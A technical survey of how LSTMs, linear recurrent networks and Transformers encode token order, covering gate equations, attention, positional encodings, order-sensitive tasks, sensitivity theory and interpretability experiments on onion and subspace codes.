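# Token order in recurrent and attention-based models: how LSTMs and Transformers represent it, and how they perform on order-sensitive tasks

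## How LSTMs and Transformers read a sequence

A sequence model is a neural network that computes an output from a series of items. In language processing, the items are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. The network converts each token into a vector of numbers. Token order often matters. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a network that only counted words could not distinguish them. A task is order-sensitive if reordering the input tokens can change the correct answer.

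The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reads tokens one at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. LSTMs were the leading models for text generation until 2017, when a group mostly at Google introduced the Transformer. A Transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and can use the vectors of earlier tokens directly when it processes later ones.

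### Recurrence and the LSTM

An LSTM is a recurrent neural network. Such a network holds a recurrent state and updates it once per token. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, write the general rule as

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

where x_t is the vector for token number t, h_{t-1} is the state before that token and h_t the state after it. The function f, whose weights come from training, is the same at every step.

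The LSTM is one choice of f. Its state has two parts, a cell vector c_t and a hidden vector h_t, and it uses gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, to control how information passes between them. The equations below follow *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), in the variant without "peephole" links from the cell to the gates. W, R and b are learned weights, σ maps a number into the range 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

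| Part | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate content | z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) | New material, between −1 and 1 |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) | How much new material enters the cell |
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) | How much of the old cell survives |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) | How much of the cell shows in h_t |
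| Cell update | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ z_t | The memory itself |
| Hidden vector | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | What the next step and the next layer receive |

In the cell update, the forget gate sets how much of an entry's old value is kept, and the input gate sets how much new content is added. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell copies the old value unchanged for as long as the gates keep those values. If the forget gate is 0.9 and nothing new comes in, about 35% of the value is left after ten tokens. If the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, the current token's content replaces the old value. The original LSTM had no forget gate. According to Greff and colleagues, a later paper added one so that the network could reset its own state. The output gate lets the cell store information that isn't useful yet without it affecting the current output. *A Way out of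 the Odyssey* (2016) calls h the "fast" part of the state, because every step recomputes it in full, and c the "slow" part.

The first four equations all contain h_{t-1}, so an LSTM cannot compute its gates at step 500 until it has finished step 499, which must wait for step 498. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) identifies these hidden-to-hidden connections as the reason an LSTM cannot process the tokens of a sequence in parallel. Parallel processing makes training on very large texts affordable.

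### Linear recurrent networks

Linear recurrent networks give up those links. Their update has the form

S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + (new content)

where S_t is usually a matrix, and where A_t and the new content depend on the current token but not on the old state. Two such steps in a row amount to one step of the same form, so a computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and get through n tokens in about log n rounds. Most recurrent models that researchers studied in 2025 and 2026 are of this kind and are not LSTMs, a preference that Merrill and colleagues put down to parallel training. The simplest version is linear attention. As Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, set it out, A_t is the identity matrix and the new content is v_t k_tᵀ, the product of a "value" vector and a "key" vector; multiplying the state by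 a vector similar to k_t then gives back something close to v_t, mixed with whatever the state holds under similar keys. The main example in what follows is Gated DeltaNet, which appears in large models such as those that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained and list. At each token it shrinks the old state by a factor between 0 and 1, removes some or all of what the state held under the key k_t, and adds the new value there. (Papers on Gated DeltaNet usually multiply the state by A_t from the right, which is only a difference of notation.) Other current designs, among them Mamba-3 and Kimi Delta Attention, differ mainly in the structure of A_t, according to *StateFlow* (2026). "Linear" applies to the state update alone: between these layers sit ordinary nonlinear ones.

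### Causal self-attention

A Transformer keeps one vector per position, called a token state, and updates all of these vectors layer by layer instead of passing a state from one token to the next. Self-attention moves information between positions. This section describes the form of self-attention given in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

One attention head works as follows. It multiplies each token state x_i by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. For every pair of positions it then computes a score, the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the length of these vectors. (Without the division, scores grow with d_k, and training slows down.) In a language model, the causal mask next sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. Finally a softmax, which exponentiates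 the scores and divides them by their sum, turns the scores for position i into weights a_ij that add up to 1. A masked position gets a weight of exactly zero. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij v_j, with a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d_k)

Suppose the third token's query scores 2 against the first key, 0 against the second and 1 against its own. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output consists mostly of the first token's value. Researchers say that the third token "attends" mainly to the first. A fourth token would not change this output.

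A single attention head computes one average per position, which blends the values of different tokens. Each layer therefore runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different heads can draw on different positions. The original 2017 Transformer had eight heads of 64 dimensions in each layer. It was a translation system with an unmasked encoder and a masked decoder. Most research on language models now concerns GPT-style models, which keep only the masked decoder.

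Each Transformer layer adds the outputs of its attention heads to the token's state. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds that result too. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Because the feedforward network handles each position separately, only attention can carry content from one token to another. The residual stream also lets heads in different layers work in sequence. If a head in the first layer copies information from token 4 to position 5, a head in the second layer can copy it from position 5 to position 9.

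The mask also saves computation when a model generates text. Adding a token to the end of a sequence cannot change any earlier token state, so the software stores the keys and values for earlier positions in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache holds a key and a value for each token in each layer, so it grows with every token. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) contrasts this growing cache with linear recurrent networks, which condense the same context into a state of fixed size.

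### Positional encodings

Apart from the mask, the attention formula does not use token positions, and it combines tokens with a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. Most Transformers therefore add a positional encoding.

The sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues gives each position a fixed vector, which the model adds to the token's vector before the first layer. The entries of the position vector come in pairs, the sine and cosine of pos/10000^(2i/d), where pos is the position, i the pair's index and d the length of the vector. The first pairs change quickly from one position to the next, and the last ones change very slowly. Moving a fixed number of positions changes the encoding by the same linear operation from any starting point, and Vaswani and colleagues expected this to help a model learn relative distances. Position vectors learned in training gave nearly identical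 results.

Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, encodes position inside each attention head instead of changing the token vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query at position i with a key at position j depends on the rotation angles only through their difference, so the encoding affects the score only through the distance i − j.

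### A fixed state against a growing store

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, contrast how the two architectures access earlier tokens. An LSTM keeps all previous input in one vector that it updates at every step, so information about a token d steps back has gone through d updates before the network uses it. A Transformer reaches the same token in one operation. The table also includes linear recurrent networks and gives the number of successive steps each design needs to process n tokens in training, when the whole text is available from the start.

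| | LSTM | Linear recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the past | Cell and hidden vectors | A matrix per head | Keys and values of every token so far |
| Size as the text grows | Constant | Constant | Proportional to n |
| Successive steps per layer | n | About log n | Constant |
| Updates between a token and its use d tokens later | d | d | One attention step |

A Transformer has a fixed depth, so a model with 32 layers applies 32 rounds of attention whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. A single-layer LSTM applies one update per token, each to the result of the one before. When every token changes the outcome of the last, the LSTM therefore has a step for each change, while the Transformer has too few layers to do the same on a long text. When a task requires retrieving one exact item from far back, the Transformer still has that item's key and value,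 but the LSTM has only what its gates preserved. The computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length because it compares every token with every earlier one, whereas in a recurrent layer it grows in proportion to the length.

### How researchers test what a network does with order

Accuracy on a task shows whether a network can use order, but not how it does so. Most of the evidence about the network's internal workings comes from four methods, which support claims of different strength.

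**Probing** means training a small classifier on a network's internal vectors to predict some property, such as which of two words came first. If the classifier succeeds, the property is correlated with those vectors and can be decoded from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use the decoded property. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Probing alone therefore can't show that the property affects the network's output.

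**Ablation** removes a component from a trained network, say one attention head, and measures how the output changes. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Because this is an intervention, it supports a causal claim, though a limited one. Zeros can exaggerate a component's importance by putting the network into a condition that never occurs in normal use, so that some of the damage comes from later layers receiving unusual input. Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. Ferrando and colleagues point to cases of "self-repair", in which later components compensate for the missing one.

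**Activation patching** is more targeted. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the order of two names, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the answer switches to the one that fits the first input, the answer depends on information in the copied vector. Patching supports causal claims in the same sense as ablation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats such a result as support for the claim that intervening at this point changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. The result does not establish that the component is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold on other kinds of input.

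Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions between components, which matters when researchers combine the results into an account of the whole model. For example, a head that moves the output by 0.5 might have a different effect after a change to an earlier head. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that single patches can miss such interactions entirely in simplified networks. The problem may be modest in practice. When the researchers changed both heads of one connected pair in the language model GPT-2 small, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. However, they tested only that pair in one small model, and the paper describes the result as exploratory.

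Retraining without a component tests a design rather than any one trained network. Greff and colleagues trained the standard LSTM and eight variants, each with a single change, on speech, handwriting and music. Across 5,400 runs, with settings tuned separately for each variant, the forget gate and the squashing function on the cell's output mattered most. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues applied the same approach to positional encodings, training Transformers with four different encodings and with none. Such comparisons support causal claims about what a component contributes to learning, provided the rest of the setup is equal. They reveal less about how the original network works, because a network trained without a component may find another way to solve the task.

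## What makes a task depend on order

A task assigns a correct answer f(x) to each input sequence x. Let π(x) stand for the same tokens in another arrangement. The function f is order-free if

f(π(x)) = f(x) for every sequence x and every rearrangement π

and order-sensitive otherwise. One counterexample is enough to show that a task is order-sensitive: 7 − 3 and 3 − 7 use the same tokens and have different answers. Finding the largest number in a list is order-free. An order-free answer depends only on how often each token occurs, so a tally of the tokens always contains enough information to compute it.

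The definition applies to a task, not a data set. Suppose the task is to name the one who chews, and the data set contains "the dog chewed the bone" but never "the bone chewed the dog". The task is order-sensitive, but a model could get every example right without using word order.

### Kinds of order dependence

Order-sensitive tasks differ in what a reader must remember. The table applies to a reader who goes through the tokens once, from left to right, and knows the question beforehand.

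| Kind | Question | Example | Least the reader must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is there an A? | AB: yes. BA: yes | Whether A has occurred |
| Co-occurrence | Are there both an A and a B? | AB: yes. BA: yes | Which of the two have occurred |
| Precedence | Does an A come before a B? | AB: yes. BA: no | Whether A has occurred, and whether a B has followed it |
| Latest value | What is x now? | x = 4, x = 2: 2. Reversed: 4 | The current value |
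| Absolute position | Which token is second? | ABC: B. BAC: A | A count up to two, then that token |
| Verbatim reproduction | What was the sequence? | ABC: ABC. CBA: CBA | Every token, in order |
| Composition of updates | Start at 3. What is the result? | Add 1, double: 8. Double, add 1: 7 | The current result |

Presence and co-occurrence are order-free, and the other five tasks are order-sensitive. An order-sensitive task does not necessarily need more memory than an order-free one. For co-occurrence, the reader has to distinguish four situations: neither letter so far, only A, only B, or both. Precedence needs only three, because the reader can ignore any B that comes before the first A.

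Verbatim reproduction is the only kind of task in the table whose memory requirement must grow with the length of the text. Storing 1,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits. But a question about absolute position needs as much memory if the reader learns which position to report only at the end, because the reader then has to keep the whole sequence.

Composition covers many different cases. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which ranks such problems by their algebraic structure, illustrates them with program statements. Treat each statement as one token:

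- **Constants.** If a program sets x to 4 and y to 2, and never changes either, the two statements can come in any order.
- **Reassignment.** If it sets x to 4 and later to 2, the last statement wins. This is the latest-value question.
- **Increments.** Adding 3 and then 5 gives the same total as adding 5 and then 3, so a program made only of increments is order-free. Mixing increments with assignments brings order back: "set x to 4, add 3" leaves 7, and "add 3, set x to 4" leaves 4.
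- **Swaps.** Let three variables hold A, B and C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. The same swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B.

Two updates commute if they have the same effect in either order. Increments commute with each other, but the two swaps do not. The formal version of state tracking is the *word problem*, which means finding the single operation that has the same effect as a whole sequence of updates.

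Reassignment and swapping tasks both need little memory, but they are solved differently. A reader with the full text in view can find a variable's latest value by going to the last assignment and ignoring the earlier ones. The answer to a swapping problem can't be read from any single swap, because each swap acts on the arrangement that the earlier ones produced. With three items, the reader only has to remember which of six possible arrangements is current.

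### Order in language, code and narrative

In language, the standard example is working out who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "the tiger punched the panther" with "the panther punched the tiger". English speakers use both the order of the nouns and the grammatical construction to tell who did what. In "the tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger still comes first but is now the victim.

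Denning and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of such sentences in four language models. The overall similarity between two sentences' vectors reflected their grammatical form, not whether the roles matched. Some attention heads captured the roles regardless of grammatical form, so the models extracted this information even though it had little influence on the overall sentence vector.

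Reassignment occurs in conversation as well as in code, for instance when a user changes a meal preference from gluten-free to Mediterranean. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) assigned a variable several values in turn and asked for the current one, adding unrelated lines to control the length of the text. The language model Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value, but at the same text length it got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the right variable, so nearly all its mistakes were about which value came last.

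Guo and colleagues also wrote logs in which 2,048 handoffs move items among 16 slots. Working out what each slot holds at the end is a composition problem. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final contents correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents.

Narrative adds a complication, because the order in which a text mentions events can differ from the order in which they happened. Compare three sentences made of the same five words:

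- She ate before she slept.
- Before she slept she ate.
- She slept before she ate.

The first two sentences describe the same order of events but mention the events in opposite orders. The third reverses the order of events. The task is therefore order-sensitive, although some rearrangements don't change the answer. A rule that assumes the first event mentioned happened first fails on the second sentence.

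Such cases are common in stories. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 English narratives and labelled how the events in each relate in time. In 23.9% of the 80,406 pairs where one event came before the other, the text mentioned the later event first. They gave five language models each story with a list of its events. The two strongest models had the most trouble with flashbacks where both the story and the list put the later event first. On those pairs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right in 74% of the answers it gave, compared with 91 to 92% when at most one of the two orders was misleading.

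Word order is often redundant, though. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took subjects, verbs and objects from real sentences and stripped the grammatical endings. They showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, and asked which noun performed the action. Participants were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian, compared with 50% for guessing. Given "chew", "bone" and "dog", people know that dogs chew bones. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10 to 15% of these clauses. Pairs like "Ray helped Lu" and "Lu helped Ray" are among the exceptions, since either person could be the helper.

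The experiment covered only simple clauses with two nouns and no pronouns, so the figure doesn't extend to whole texts. Still, it means a model can score well on ordinary sentences while making little use of order. A test of order needs examples where both arrangements are plausible and have different answers.

### Order sensitivity and difficulty

It would be natural to expect order-sensitive tasks to be the hard ones. Two simple tasks on strings of two symbols show otherwise.

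In the parity task, a model must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The order of the bits doesn't affect the answer, but the task is still hard for Transformers. The best one that Delétang and colleagues trained scored 52% on strings longer than its training examples, where guessing gives 50%, while an LSTM scored 100%.

Comparing the first and last tokens of a string is order-sensitive, since they differ in aab and match in aba, but it is easy. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, study this task as "even pairs", which asks whether "ab" and "ba" together occur an even number of times. Each such pair marks a change of letter, and an even number of changes leads back to the starting letter, so the answer is yes exactly when the first and last letters match. Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer Transformer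 learns to solve this task through training. For parity, their one-layer model needed chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate results and reads them back in.

These two tasks differ in how many single-token changes would alter the answer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives the standard definition of this property, called sensitivity, for a yes-or-no function f of n bits. The sensitivity of f at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings.

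For the string 0110, flipping any of the four bits changes the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 4 there. Whether the first and last bits match has a sensitivity of 2, because only flipping the first or last bit changes the answer. This kind of sensitivity concerns replacing a single token, whereas order sensitivity concerns rearranging the tokens, and the two can occur in any combination.

| Function of n bits | Order-sensitive? | Average sensitivity |
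|---|---|---|
| Does a 1 occur? | No | 2n/2ⁿ, almost 0 for long strings |
| Are more than half the bits 1s? (majority) | No | Proportional to √n |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (parity) | No | n |
| Is the first bit a 1? | Yes | 1 |
| Do the first and last bits match? | Yes | 2 |
| Is the number of 1s in odd-numbered positions odd? | Yes | About n/2 |

In a random string of 101 bits, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually is 101 for parity, about 8 on average for majority, and 1 for identifying the first bit.

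Attention helps explain why Transformers struggle with high sensitivity. A head that gives every position equal weight computes the share of 1s in the string. For majority, the model only has to check whether that share is above one half. Flipping one bit in a string of length n changes the share by 1/n, which rarely changes the answer. Parity requires the answer to reverse with every step of 1/n, and the steps get smaller as the string gets longer.

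Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved a limit of this kind. The average sensitivity of any function a one-layer Transformer computes grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Parity has average sensitivity n, so one layer cannot compute it on strings of every length. Two layers are enough in principle, but the known two-layer constructions rely on unusual features, such as a positional encoding that depends on the length of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that uses ordinary softmax attention and none of those features.

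Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that trained Transformers fail on functions that a few layers can compute because the solutions are fragile. They proved that when a Transformer computes a highly sensitive function, even a tiny random change to its weights will substantially change its answers on long enough inputs. Their lower bound on this change depends on the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length. This ratio is always 1 for parity, but for majority it shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it has trouble finding a solution when all nearby weight settings compute something else. In their experiments, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the training strings got longer, while those for majority showed no significant change.

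*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) gave an earlier proof for a simplified Transformer in which each head reads a single position. This model cannot do any task in which fixing some constant share of the tokens can never determine the answer. That rules out parity, where one unknown bit leaves the answer undetermined, but not checking that a string contains only 1s, where a single 0 determines the answer. Neither task depends on order and both need only two states of memory, so neither order nor memory explains why the simplified Transformer can do the second but not the first.

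LSTMs are also better at learning low-sensitivity functions than high-sensitivity ones, at least when the functions are random. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, trained LSTMs on random functions of 7, 10 or 15 bits. The networks learned the low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but did little better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones after 100,000 training steps. However, LSTMs learn parity well even though it has the highest possible sensitivity, probably because it has a simple step-by-step procedure, flipping one stored bit at each 1, while a random function usually has none. Sensitivity therefore predicts difficulty better for Transformers than for LSTMs.

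Transformers can also fail on tasks with low sensitivity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found that they can fail on longer strings even when the task is only to check whether the first bit is a 1. The answer depends on one token, but the model must keep attending to that token as the number of other tokens grows.

### The 1997 temporal order experiments

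In their 1997 work on the LSTM, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested whether the network could classify a sequence by the order of two symbols that were far apart.

Each sequence began with the symbol E and ended with B, the cue to answer. The symbols between them were random letters from a, b, c and d, except at two positions, which each held an X or a Y. The network had to assign the sequence to one of four classes: X then X, X then Y, Y then X, or Y then Y. At least 30 steps separated the two symbols, and about 40 or more came between the second symbol and the end. The network received an error signal only after the last symbol. A harder version used three such symbols and eight classes.

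| | Two symbols | Three symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 100 to 110 | 100 to 110 |
| Positions of the X or Y symbols | 10–20, 50–60 | 10–20, 33–43, 66–76 |
| Best accuracy from counts alone, with equally common classes | 75% | 50% |
| Weights in the network | 156 | 308 |
| Training sequences needed, on average | 31,390 | 571,100 |
| Errors on 2,560 new sequences | 1 | 2 |

An answer counted as correct if every output was within 0.3 of its target. The errors in the table are averages over 20 training runs for two symbols and 10 for three symbols, and no run made more than three errors. A network that only counted Xs and Ys could not have distinguished X then Y from Y then X, so these results show that the LSTM used order. They don't show which kind of order it used. The windows for the symbols never overlapped, so checking for an X in the first 20 positions would have worked as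 well as checking whether X came before Y. The test sequences were also no longer than the training sequences.

The networks were very small. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, a technical-report version of the work, show the one for two symbols, which had two memory blocks of two cells each. Without the later forget gate, the cell update was simply

c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ z_t

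so whatever entered a cell stayed there unless later input cancelled it, and a closed input gate kept the random letters out.

Typical solutions needed only one of the two blocks. In one solution, a first X made the cell's value positive and a first Y made it negative. When the second symbol arrived, the cell's output fed back into its input, so the first symbol counted twice and the sign of the cell's value showed which symbol had come first. If X is worth +1 and Y is worth −1, then X followed by Y gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while Y followed by X gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

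## How a recurrent state records order

An LSTM updates its state in the order of the text and has no positional encoding. Whether the final state retains any information about that order depends on how the updates change the state.

### Updates that do not commute

In the rule h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), each token determines a function from the old state to the new one. If U_A and U_B are the functions for tokens A and B, then reading AB from a starting state h_0 gives U_B(U_A(h_0)), and reading BA gives U_A(U_B(h_0)). If the two functions commute, both sequences produce the same state, and a later layer that receives only that state cannot distinguish them.

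Adding a fixed vector for each token is an update that commutes, so a plain sum of word vectors can't record order.

An LSTM cell can avoid this through its forget gate or through feedback. If the gates depend only on the current token and the cell starts at zero, the sequence AB leaves f_B i_A z_A + i_B z_B in the cell, and BA leaves i_A z_A + f_A i_B z_B. These are equal if both forget gates are 1. If the forget gates are 0.5 and the input gates are 1, AB leaves 0.5 z_A + z_B and BA leaves z_A + 0.5 z_B. With feedback, the gates and the candidate content also read h_{t-1}, so what a token adds to the cell can depend on the tokens before it. The 1997 LSTM had feedback but no forget gate.

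Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, removed the feedback and kept the gates, leaving the cell update as the only recurrence in each layer. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text for language modelling, the stripped network reached a perplexity of 83.3, against 83.9 for the full LSTM (lower is better). Removing the gates and keeping the feedback raised perplexity to 140.9. In English-to-German translation, the stripped network did slightly worse than the full one. The gated cell update therefore seems to be enough for most of what an LSTM does on such text, although scores on these tasks depend on much besides word order.

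A network that can record order may not do so. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the order of the input doesn't affect the answer. They found that a plain sum of letter vectors approximated the networks' states well.

### Two worked examples

The first example is the precedence question of whether an A comes before a B. Answering it takes two memory bits, both 0 at the start. Bit a becomes 1 once an A has been seen, and bit b becomes 1 once a B has been seen after an A.

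- On A, set a to 1.
- On B, set b to 1 if a is 1.
- On any other token, change nothing.

| Text | Start (a, b) | After the first token | After the second token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| BA | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | No |

An LSTM can implement this with one cell per bit. A large bias holds the candidate content at about 1. A cell sets its bit by closing the forget gate and opening the input gate, and keeps it by doing the reverse. Let [A] be 1 if the current token is A and 0 otherwise. The input gate of the first cell can then be

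i_a = σ(20[A] − 10)

which is 0.99995 on an A and 0.00005 on anything else. The forget gate uses the same expression with the sign reversed.

The second cell has to check the token and the first bit together. If the output gate is open, a bit of 1 shows in the hidden vector as tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the gate can be

i_b = σ(20[B] + 20h_a − 28)

with h_a taken from the previous step. When a B follows an A, the sum in brackets is about 7.2 and the gate is almost fully open. For a B with no earlier A the sum is −8, and for another token after an A it is about −12.8, so the gate stays shut.

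After BA, the state is the same as after A alone, so the two bits don't preserve the text.

The state in the second example does keep the text. It has one entry per symbol, and the network writes each token into its symbol's entry at half the strength of the previous token.

| Text | Halving strengths (A, B) | Equal strengths (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| AB | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| BA | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) |
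| ABA | (1.25, 0.5) | (2, 1) |

We can read ABA back from (1.25, 0.5), starting with the last token. The larger entry is A's, so the last token is A. Subtracting 1 from that entry and doubling both entries gives (0.5, 1), so the token before it is B. Subtracting 1 from B's entry and doubling again gives (1, 0), so the first token is A.

This works only if the strengths fall fast enough. With halving, the strengths of all the later tokens add up to less than that of the first, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... never reaches 1. If each token had 0.8 times the strength of the one before, ABB would give (1, 1.44), and the readout would wrongly start with B.

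An LSTM could produce the halving code by keeping its forget gates at 1 and closing its input gates by half at each step. Levy and colleagues write out the cell as a sum over all the tokens so far:

c_t = Σ_{j ≤ t} (i_j ⊙ f_{j+1} ⊙ … ⊙ f_t) ⊙ z_j

In an LSTM's cell state, a token's weight is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. Closing the input gates over time gives the earliest tokens the most weight. Forget gates below 1 favour the latest tokens, because they shrink the weights of earlier tokens, which can never increase again.

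### Three accounts of trained networks

A recurrent network learns its encoding of token order during training, so researchers have to infer the encoding from the network's states. Three proposals treat the state as a sum with one term per token. Each term uses e(x), a vector for the token x, and the proposals differ in how the term changes with the token's position j.

| Code | Term for token x at position j | What marks the position |
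|---|---|---|
| Subspace | e(x), written into dimensions reserved for position j | Which dimensions hold the token |
| Onion | s_j e(x), where s_j shrinks as j grows | The size of the term |
| Spiral | s_j e(x), in a direction that turns as j grows | Size and direction |

The halving example is an onion code, so named because a reader peels off the largest layer to reach the next.

There is good evidence for the general form, at least in gated recurrent units (GRUs), close relatives of the LSTM that have a single state vector. McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then replaced the part of the network that reads the list with a formula that adds up letter-position pairs, with positions counted from both ends. The unchanged rest of the network still produced the whole correct output more than 99% of the time on average. For reversal,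 positions counted from the end alone did nearly as well, while positions counted from the start did poorly, so the code depends on the task. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues had earlier found a similar result for GRUs that reproduced digit sequences, in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). In the same study, a plain sum of word vectors already approximated the encodings fairly well for models of natural sentences, including one built on LSTMs.

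The letter-position formula covers all three codes. To choose between them, researchers edit the state according to one code and check whether the network then outputs the intended sequence.

### GRUs that repeat random sequences

The onion proposal comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 entries to read one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. During the repetition, the network received each of its own outputs as the next input. Networks with 48 entries repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 repeated 97%, and all the larger ones repeated 100%.

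To test for subspaces, Csordás and colleagues ran a trained network on two sequences and copied part of the final state from one run into the other, a form of activation patching. They chose which part to copy by learning a rotation of the state and an assignment of its dimensions to positions. They tried this with one subspace per token and with one per pair of neighbouring tokens.

To test for an onion code, they replaced a token at position j by adding a vector to the state h:

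h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e(new) − e(old)), with s_j = g ⊙ γ^j + βj + b

Training fitted the token vectors e and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b while the GRU's weights stayed fixed. An edit counted as successful only if the whole output sequence was correct.

| Entries in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
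| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The large networks have a subspace for each position. In the two smallest sizes, only the onion edit worked. The onion edit's accuracy dropped to 21% when γ and β were fixed at 1, so that the strengths no longer fell off exponentially.

The gates' behavior is consistent with this explanation. In a network with 1,024 entries, different gate entries closed sharply at different positions, and each group of entries stopped changing, with one token stored in it. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, much as the strengths halve in the example above.

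The onion edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network marks position by size. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate gates that close sharply because it fits a separate decay for every entry. The case for an onion code in the small networks therefore also depends on the failure of the subspace edits.

Small networks may learn this code because it needs fewer directions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to keep separate in 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 directions, used at different magnitudes. But reading it requires feedback, because the network needs the token it has just produced as input in order to remove that token from the state. On networks with 64-entry states, a linear probe that read all the tokens at once got 1% of sequences right, while a probe that subtracted each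 token before reading the next got 97%.

When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs without feedback, the networks with 64-entry states still learned to repeat the sequences, but they stored pairs of tokens in subspaces instead of using an onion code. How a network stores order therefore depends on how it has to use the stored sequence as well as on the size of its state.

### An LSTM that repeats English words

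All of these intervention results are for GRUs and random tokens. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on an LSTM that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, given as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The network has a single layer of 128 units, so its cell and hidden vectors together contain 256 numbers.

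They first measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as an onion code requires. In untrained networks of the same design, the change did not shrink, so the LSTM had learned the decline. An onion code also requires a phoneme to change the state in the same direction at every position, but the directions were similar only at neighbouring positions and were nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

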